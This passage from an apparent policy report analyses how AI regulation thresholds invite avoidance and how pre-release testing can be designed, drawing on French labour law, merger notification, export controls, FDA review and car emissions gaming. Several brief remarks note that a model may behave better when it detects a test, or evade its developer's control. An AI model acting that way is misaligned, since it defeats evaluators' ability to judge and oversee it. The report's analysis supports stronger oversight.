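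A firm's incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on whether the duties attach to the model or to the company. In the American states, a developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer, so shrinking its next model will not free it from the company-wide duties. The EU's heavier duties attach to each model, so the developer has a reason to stay below the threshold with every release.

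### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence of bunching comes from French labour law, which becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the labour ministry detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

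Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly for about 200,000 manufacturing firms. The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases, but in France unusually many firms had 49 employees and the number dropped sharply at 50. Firms with 49 were also about three times as likely as firms with 47 to be the same size a year later. From the shape of the distribution, the economists estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, no firm would choose to have between 50 and 58 employees, a gap about as wide as the one in the $16 million example.

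But the employee numbers in the tax records are those the firms declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated these numbers from payroll records, where errors bring heavy fines, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms just above it tended to declare 49, so those with 50 employees left out one, those with 51 left out two, and so on.

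Whether a firm had a works council depended more on the headcount it declared than on its true size. About 60% of firms that declared 50 or more employees had one, compared with about 25% of those that declared just under 50. At a true size of 50, there was practically no jump. A wrong headcount on the tax form brought no tax penalty, and unions had little other information about a firm's size, because the legal headcount is hard to calculate and nobody publishes it. Firms that under-declared kept growing about as fast as the others. Many of them were therefore evading the law, whereas the original study had treated them as avoiding it by staying small.

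Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, partly because investment per worker also rises just below the threshold. But that rise fits misreporting as well as firms staying small on purpose, since a firm that leaves out some of its workers will also appear to invest more in each of the rest. Garicano and colleagues also found a drop in the number of firms at 50 workers in payroll data, though it was less clear. Some firms may well have stayed small on purpose, but Askenazy and colleagues tested for misreporting more directly, by comparing two counts of the same workforce under the same definition.

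An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, because it also starts from self-reported figures. If those figures cluster just below 10^25, the regulator should compare them with data-centre records before concluding that developers are training smaller models.

### American mergers below the notification line

Since 1976, firms planning a large merger in the United States have had to notify the competition authorities and wait before completing it. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the main reporting threshold rose from $10 million to $50 million in 2001. The change affected only which mergers had to be reported, and mergers that harmed competition remained illegal.

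*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares mergers that a higher threshold had just exempted from reporting with larger ones that firms still had to report. It also compares mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. The *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (Wollmann, 2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year, nearly all of which firms would not have attempted under the old threshold. A regulator that raises a threshold should therefore expect riskier behaviour below it, as well as fewer reports.

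Stapp (2019) objected in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the study had not shown how the extra mergers affected competition. Later research has shown this for one industry, kidney dialysis. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt mergers of dialysis providers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse. Requiring firms to report all dialysis mergers from 1996 to 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought benefits of roughly $2 billion.

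Firms below the threshold also disclosed less about their mergers. In Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), deals with no published price increased by nearly 50% relative to other deals by the end of the period studied. Publishing the terms of an exempt deal can only attract the authorities' attention. A developer just below a compute threshold has a similar reason not to disclose how it trained its model.

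None of this shows that firms shrink deals to stay below the merger-reporting threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, looked for this directly in American deals from 2001 to 2019. They found 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below the threshold, mostly between rivals in the same industry. These deals more often included payments that depend on the acquired company's later results, which give the buyer some freedom in valuing the deal.

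Wollmann had warned that it is hard to test for bunching below a $50 million threshold because people like round numbers. There were 293 deals at exactly $50 million, and no more than ten in any of the four narrow price bands closest to it. But the threshold has risen from $50 million with the size of the economy since 2005, and Kepler and colleagues found no bunching at the next year's threshold or in industries that are always exempt. Their finding that deals bunch just below the current threshold seems sound, although Wollmann found no bunching among dialysis mergers.

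Even so, the deals bunched just below the threshold are a small part of what the authorities miss. Kepler and colleagues calculate that reviewing them would have increased in-depth investigations by only 4% to 6%. The level of a threshold probably matters more than how many deals fall just below it.

### Linking small computers to get around an export limit

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers, which it rated in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. By late 2000, an exporter needed a licence to sell a machine above 28,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines, and a buyer could link many weaker ones that needed no licence. Ten machines rated at 20,000 MTOPS each add up to 200,000, though some of that is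 lost in the connections. The report showed that the limit could not prevent this, but it did not show how often buyers did it.

The limit also went out of date quickly. The controls had been revised four times since 1993, according to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that in January 2002 the president announced that the threshold for countries such as China, India and Russia would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly seven times the limit just over a year earlier. In *H200*, a commentary on more recent chip controls, Lewis attributes the problems with the old controls to the same two weaknesses.

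Manufacturers can also design a product to fit a limit. Nvidia made its A800 and H800 chips to comply with the American export limits of 2022, and the government tightened the limits a year later.

### A simulation of firms learning where the line is

Honest firms can see from a clear rule what they have to do, but other firms can also see how little they can get away with. Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) studies this with a computer simulation of 80 firms under a limit on risky conduct. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn from their profits and copy successful rivals.

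The share of firms in a narrow band just inside the limit was 36.7% under a vague rule and 41.1% under a clear, machine-readable one. Average harm was about 15% higher under the clear rule. When the regulator kept adjusting the rule in response to harm and clustering, harm fell slightly, but clustering hardly changed because firms moved to just inside the new limit.

The best design with a clear rule combined partly random audits with a check on actual harm, without increasing the expected number of audits. Clustering fell to 38.0%, and harm fell back to about its level under the vague rule. The check on actual harm produced most of the reduction in harm.

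All the inputs are invented, including what each strategy costs and how much harm it does, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how many real firms would behave this way. The simulation also leaves out courts, which makes the vague rule look better than it would in practice. It does show that, under fairly simple assumptions, a clear threshold can lead firms to bunch just below it, and that moving the threshold often may not stop them.

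### Whether AI developers are bunching

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether developers are keeping models just below the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because even Epoch AI's best estimates are too rough to distinguish a model at 95% of a threshold from one at 105%.

Even exact compute figures would be weak evidence of whether firms stay just below a threshold, because there are so few models. Epoch AI's list to mid-2025 has 31 models with estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If they were spread as evenly as the planned runs in the example, only two or three would be within 20% of 10^25, so finding none there could easily be chance.

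Regulators could detect clustering below a threshold better with developers' own compute records. The EU's AI Office expects notifications only from developers above its threshold, so it cannot see whether models cluster just below it. It would need compute figures for models down to perhaps half the threshold, including some models that predate the law, to check whether any cluster is new.

### Phasing duties in

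A legislature can spread the duties over several thresholds instead of imposing them all at one. Suppose it splits the $64 million package into four parts of $16 million, which begin at one, two, four and eight times the original threshold. Suppose also that cutting a run to stay below a threshold costs the same at each one. Developers would then cut about 32 of the 100 planned runs, compared with 15 under the single threshold. But each of these runs avoids only a quarter of the package, so the total value of the duties avoided falls from about $935 million to $507 million.

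Phasing in duties in steps above the original threshold weakens protection until the full duties apply. A model at 1.5 times the threshold is now subject to only a quarter of the duties it was before, although it is no safer. The legislature can avoid this by starting the steps below the original threshold, but then it has to regulate more small developers.

Duties can also be delayed until a firm has stayed above the threshold for some time. A 2019 French law made some obligations, including profit-sharing, depend on five consecutive years above the threshold, so a temporary increase in staff no longer triggers them. Five years would be far too long for AI. A few months might be reasonable for setting up an annual audit, but a grace period for testing would let a developer release its first large model untested.

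### Adding triggers and counting related training together

A rule is harder to avoid if it has a second trigger and either one is enough to bring a developer under it. Suppose a developer in the $16 million example must also keep its revenue below a limit to escape the duties, and this costs it $7 million. Stopping at the compute line is then worth only $9 million, and the range shrinks from 20% to 15%. But the rule will also cover some companies with harmless models.

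Joining the triggers with "and" makes avoidance easier, because a developer can stay below whichever threshold is easier to avoid. The American states' heavier duties work this way, applying only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. Merger law has a similar gap. In 2022 the ordinary notification threshold was $101 million, but according to Wollmann a company whose assets were mainly patents or other intellectual property could sell for up to $404 million without a notification.

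The export controls failed because they counted each machine separately. An AI rule has the same weakness if developers can split training among several runs, models or affiliated companies and have each part counted separately. The remedy is to add up all the training that contributes to a model, whoever carried it out.

Adding up related compute requires a definition of "related", and a broad one will cover people the legislature did not have in mind. A small firm that spends a few days adapting someone else's large model could have all of the original compute counted against it, and take on the duties that follow. *A Growing Yard*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out a similar problem with American controls on AI chips, which would also cover ordinary processors once they become fast enough, although the government apparently did not mean to include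 them. A rule for AI models could count the original compute against a firm that adapts a model only if the firm adds a substantial amount of its own.

### Designation and anti-avoidance clauses

If a regulator can designate models below the threshold, a developer that stops there may still have to comply. Suppose the developer in the $16 million example expects a 50% chance of designation. Stopping below the threshold then saves it only $8 million on average, and the range falls from 20% to 14%.

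The merger record suggests that the power to designate does little without reporting. American authorities could always investigate mergers exempt from reporting, but after 2001 they rarely investigated the newly exempt ones. Designation therefore needs some light reporting below the threshold. Designation also creates uncertainty for developers that chose a small model for ordinary reasons.

A general anti-avoidance clause is narrower. It applies the duties to any developer that arranged its training, ownership or release mainly to escape them. Suppose such a developer has a one-in-four chance of having to meet the $16 million duties and pay a $32 million penalty. The expected cost is $12 million, which reduces the gain from stopping below the threshold to $4 million and the range to 10%.

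American merger law already forbids firms to manipulate the value of a deal to avoid notification. Wollmann attributes the fact that dialysis deals don't cluster just below the threshold to this legal risk. But Kepler and colleagues found more deals there than expected in their own study, which shows that such a ban is not enough by itself.

It is hard to prove that a developer stayed below a threshold to avoid the rules. It may have trained a smaller model because it had a limited budget, too few chips or customers who want quick answers. To prove the motive, the regulator would need internal documents or testimony from staff. If it applied an anti-gaming clause too eagerly, it could punish companies for making their training more efficient. It could reduce that risk by publishing examples and letting developers ask for a ruling before a large training run. The paper by He recommends that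 signs of gaming should normally lead to a review, with notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision, rather than to automatic liability.

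## How much testing to require before release

For the most advanced models, how much a rule demands of developers depends largely on the testing it requires. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own tests, and no test result blocks a release. Several federal proposals from 2026 would go further, though none had become law by 5 December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills among them that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

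### What makes a testing duty light or heavy

A testing duty can cover a few dangers or many. The American AI Security Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover serious cyber threats and AI assistance with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add loss of control over a model. Each extra danger needs its own tests and experts, so a longer list costs more, and a team with a fixed budget will examine each danger less closely.

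The list also affects when testing has to happen. A model that could help a novice make a weapon is dangerous mainly once outsiders can use it, but a model that evades its developer's control can do damage while still inside the company, so a test just before release comes too late. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A duty to test only at release would not cover those models while the companies kept them in-house.

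*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that developers might eventually need a regulator's approval even before starting a large training run, as companies already do before a rocket launch. There would be no model to examine yet, so the regulator would have to judge a forecast and plans.

Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as passing. They could require the developer only to run the tests and report the results honestly. They could require reasonable steps against catastrophe, which would leave a court to decide later what was reasonable. Or they could set a numerical limit, such as fewer than one safeguard failure per 1,000 attempts.

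Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are instead acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, and it would still pass at a 4% chance. This standard permits more danger when a model looks more valuable, so its developer has an incentive to forecast large benefits.

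A bad test result can lead to anything from advice to a ban on release. A developer may ignore advice. If the government has to go to court, it must prove its case while the model may already be on sale. With a veto, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator is satisfied, so every delay or false alarm hurts the developer and its customers. Belfield's version of a veto is fairly flexible, since the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing.

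### The American proposals of 2026

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a conventional approval system. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill is with two House committees.

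The FRONTIER Act would rely on private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws, but the heaviest duties would apply only to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each of these developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate, both for models it uses internally and for those it releases.

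The verifier would report at least every six months, and no release would have to wait for a report. If the verifier found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about it, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The government would see the findings and the public would see a redacted version, but a bad report would not in itself stop a release.

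According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours. The suspension would last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full written one, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

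King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon go out of date. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model of verification, also supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The lack of that power looks like the bill's main weakness, because until then a developer whose precautions are plainly inadequate faces little more than bad publicity.

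The bill is still in committee, and its text may soon change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar spent the late summer negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce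 secretary might be able to demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps.

Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled. The senators had published no legislative text by then. In November Cruz still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Maria Cantwell, their senior member on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal standards and "continuous" testing by government and third parties. Her October framework contains no legislative text either, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). President Trump, who could veto any bill, has encouraged the industry to police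 itself, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The company's head of federal affairs, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, explained that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block the model and support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment.

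On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a much stricter outline in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of progress. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Regulators could also hold back models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Nobody has turned the outline into a bill.

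The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During the wait, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. This would give evaluators time to study the model before it helped build its successor. But "much more capable" needs a careful definition, or developers could avoid the wait. Suppose a gain of 10 points on some capability index triggers it. A developer that trains three models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, would gain 12 points without waiting. Measuring each model against the last one that went through the wait would prevent this.

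| Proposal | Dangers covered | When | After a bad result | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Before release; 30 days plus a possible 30 | Developer must generally follow the recommendations before release | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Continuously, including internal use | Recommendations and publicity; suspension if catastrophe is imminent | In House committees; Trahan is revising it |
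| Senate talks | Catastrophic risks | Not settled | Government could block release; developer could sue | Stalled, no text |
| Amodei's outline | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control, national security | Training, internal use and release, plus a 60 to 90 day wait | Regulator could block training, internal use or release | Essay only |

### Objections from David Sacks

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are seeking rules that shut out smaller rivals. His core argument, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that testing is a fixed cost that big laboratories can absorb, and that it does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks is right about fixed costs. A $10 million review would take 0.1% of the annual spending of a company that spends $10 billion, but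 half that of a company that spends $20 million.

But how far the objection applies depends on which companies and models a proposal covers. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would deal only with very large companies, and Amodei's outline would also exempt smaller ones. The American AI Security Act is more open to the objection because the Commerce Department would decide later which models it covers. Exempting small models also has a drawback, since users can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

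Sacks also expects a queue. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him describing federal testing before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers wait for their licences. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 17 new models will pass 10^26 operations during 2026. If a team needs 30 days to test each one, two teams could handle the 510 days of work, provided releases were evenly spaced. But if developers also made five substantial modifications to each model, the total would rise to 102 reviews, which would require at least nine teams. Congress can avoid a long queue, but only by paying for the testers and defining "substantial" narrowly.

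A more political objection is that officials who can veto a model's release would use that power to control what models tell people. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks predicts that regulators would demand changes over "disinformation" before they approved a model. This criticism would be fair if the standard for a veto were vague, but a short list of physical and cyber dangers leaves much less room for abuse, as does the FRONTIER Act's exclusion of information that is already public.

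The executive branch can also act without any of these bills. According to the same article, a Commerce Department directive in June 2026 cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what it says was about 90 minutes' warning. The FRONTIER Act would limit the government's power by letting federal officials restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure, which includes written findings and a hearing.

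Sacks argues that companies worried about their own models can slow down. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he points out that Anthropic and OpenAI set their own pace, and that product liability already gives them a reason to be careful. Anthropic has since shown that a company can slow down by choice, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei presents the delay as an experiment, not a lasting commitment, and The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes him as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and reduces only the danger from its own models.

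Liability has a limit too, because no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei calls for regulation in addition to liability. Its sharper criticism of the outline is that the major laboratories already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

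### Objections from supporters of a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think testing is the wrong remedy. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Common Dreams (2026) collects criticisms of Amodei's outline from others who want stricter rules. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the 60 to 90 day wait too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so reviewing models one at a time would let companies carry on dangerously with official approval.

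Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Westover and Sheffield doubt the last claim, so asserting it does not answer them. A better reply is that a permanent ban needs tests too. The sponsors' summary, reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance, and someone would have to measure that. A temporary pause on all advanced development avoids this problem, but it also stops models that would have been harmless. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a test can show.

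### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a law requires safeguards that fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. So a tester who runs 3,000 trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000.

To estimate how many trials without a failure are needed to rule out a given failure rate, a tester can divide 3 by that rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, a single failure raises the requirement from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700.

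A deadline limits how many trials experts can run. If each trial takes an expert one hour, 20 experts working eight-hour days need 19 working days for 3,000 trials, just within the 30-day deadline in the American AI Security Act. They would need about nine months for 30,000 trials. Automated trials are far quicker, but they rely on software to judge whether an answer would have helped an attacker.

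The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and neither is likely. If the tester words each of 300 different attacks in ten ways, and the wording makes no difference, there are only 300 independent trials, which rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. Real attackers search for a method that works, share it and use it repeatedly, rather than picking methods at random. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may also behave better during the test.

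Even when the measured failure rate is correct, the expected harm also depends on how often people try to misuse the model and how much damage each success does. If people make a million attempts, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows almost 1,000 successes. That may be tolerable for requests to write spam but not for requests to design a pathogen. For the worst dangers, it is more useful to know whether a skilled and determined team can get the dangerous help at all, and 3,000 failed attempts by a mediocre team do not settle that.

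### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose that delaying a model's release costs $10 million a day and that an accident would cost $100 billion. A 60-day delay then costs $600 million, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 0.6 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.4%. A 30-day delay needs to lower it by only 0.3 points.

A delay makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to find and fix problems, and the early days of testing will often find the most. Suppose the first 20 days of a 60-day delay lower the chance of an accident by 0.5 percentage points and the next 40 by only 0.1. The first 20 days cost $200 million and prevent $500 million of expected damage, while the other 40 cost $400 million and prevent $100 million. Comparing only the totals would show that the 60-day delay breaks even, but not that a 20-day delay is the best rule in this case.

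The daily cost of delay is hard to estimate. A developer's lost revenue overstates the public's loss if customers can make do with the previous model for two months, but understates it if the new model would have helped doctors find treatments or companies repair their software before hackers attacked it. Customers might also turn to a rival with weaker safeguards, in which case the delay would remove less of the danger.

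Using the $100 billion figure means treating a catastrophe as an ordinary expense, although most people would pay more than the expected cost to avoid something irreversible. Nobody can measure a 0.6-percentage-point change in the chance of an event that has never happened, either. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes people state their assumptions. Someone who opposes a 60-day review at these costs has to believe that it would lower the risk by less than 0.6 percentage points.

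### Delay and unsafe approvals in drug regulation

Sacks cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, as a warning about delay. Its record does include serious harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year, though critics replied that the decline had begun before the law. A regulator also has a reason to be too slow, because the public can see the patients harmed by a bad drug but rarely those who died waiting for a good one.

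Approving a bad drug can do just as much harm. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug reviews without weakening them. It let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% to 3.5%.

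In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew. The faster reviews were apparently well worth having, but the FDA achieved them partly by hiring reviewers, so this is better evidence for funding a tester properly than for testing less.

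Deadlines may also have done some damage. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered in the weeks before the FDA's deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal that other drugs had. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, that would mean about 10% of those approved near a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. The plausible range for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which would put the share between under 3% and 36%.

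FDA officials replied that the study had some drugs' approval dates wrong and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and reported that the link remained. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. But the deadlines were not assigned at random, and the drugs approved at the last minute may have been the doubtful ones from the start. The evidence makes rushed approval a reasonable worry, but it doesn't prove that the deadlines caused the harm.

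### When the tester is late

The American AI Security Act would put more pressure on the tester than the FDA's deadlines do. The developer could release the model if the National Security Agency missed its deadline, whereas a drug stays off the market while a late FDA review continues. An official still unsure on day 60 would have to sign off, let the model be released unreviewed, or quickly write recommendations demanding enough to hold it back.

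American drug law once worked much the same way. Under a 1938 statute, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, and the agency could extend the period to 180 days. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the waiting period. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but never went on general sale in the United States. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval.

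That system worked because of one stubborn reviewer, and a legislature can't count on having one. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a tester reviews 20 models a year and is late with four of them, and that one model in ten is dangerous. Holding the four late models for another 30 days costs $1.2 billion, at $10 million a day per model. Releasing them puts out an average of 0.4 dangerous models a year without a finished review. Holding them is therefore worthwhile if finishing the review would prevent at least $3 billion of expected harm per dangerous model. But reviews probably run late more often when the early results are worrying. If the late models are twice as likely as the others to be dangerous, the threshold falls to $1.8 billion.

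Lawmakers can keep a deadline without letting developers with something to hide gain by answering slowly. The period should begin only when the developer has handed over everything the law requires, and it should pause while a request for information is unanswered. If the tester still needs more time, a judge could grant a short extension for stated reasons, which would also discourage the agency from delaying out of caution.

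What happens when the tester misses a deadline could also vary with the model and how it is released. Automatic release is reasonable for a modest update to a model that has already passed, but a bad idea for a model whose own developer has found a dangerous capability. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the tester can finish the review after release and, if the law allows it, order the developer to switch the model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a missed deadline should never be enough to permit publication.

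## Who runs the tests, and how firms game them

A long test with a strict pass mark protects the public only if the result shows how the product behaves in ordinary use. Every test covers a limited set of conditions, and a firm can improve its results under those conditions without improving how the product behaves elsewhere. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

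A stricter pass mark can make gaming more tempting. Suppose a developer can raise its model's safety score by 10 points through real improvements for $5 million, but a 30-point gain would cost $45 million because the later gains are harder. Tuning the model to the test would produce either gain for $20 million. A developer choosing the cheaper option would make its model safer if the law required a 10-point gain, but would tune the model to the test if the law required 30.

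### European cars in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union had this problem when it limited carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. It announced the limit in 2007, finalised it in 2009 and phased it in between 2012 and 2015. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it, and carmakers that left their fleets unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to tax cars according to their official emissions.

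The official fuel consumption figures came from a laboratory, where a professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared these figures with the fuel that Dutch drivers actually bought. Their data covered 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers, most of them in company cars, who entered their mileage at the pump.

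Cars released before 2007 used 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For cars released in 2014, the gap was almost 55%. Those cars officially used less than 4 litres per 100 kilometres, but they used 5.9 on the road. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel use since the policy began was false. The gap widened for all ten brands with the most data.

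The rules did not expressly forbid carmakers from modifying the cars they sent for testing. American rules were much more explicit about the condition of the test car. According to media and industry accounts, carmakers removed side mirrors, roof racks and optional equipment, taped over the seams and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the exact speeds used in the test. Outside facilities ran the tests, but the carmakers funded them.

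Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Its diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched the car to a low-emission mode (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*). The scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, rather than carbon dioxide. An AI model may likewise behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, even if nobody programmed it to.

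The timing strongly suggests that the carbon dioxide limit caused the gaming, but the limit applied to all carmakers at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Company-car drivers may also have unusual habits, although this would distort the trend only if those habits changed over time. The gap still grew by about 34 percentage points with controls for the car's model and age and the date of driving. The limit may still have reduced fuel use, since consumption on the road fell from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models.

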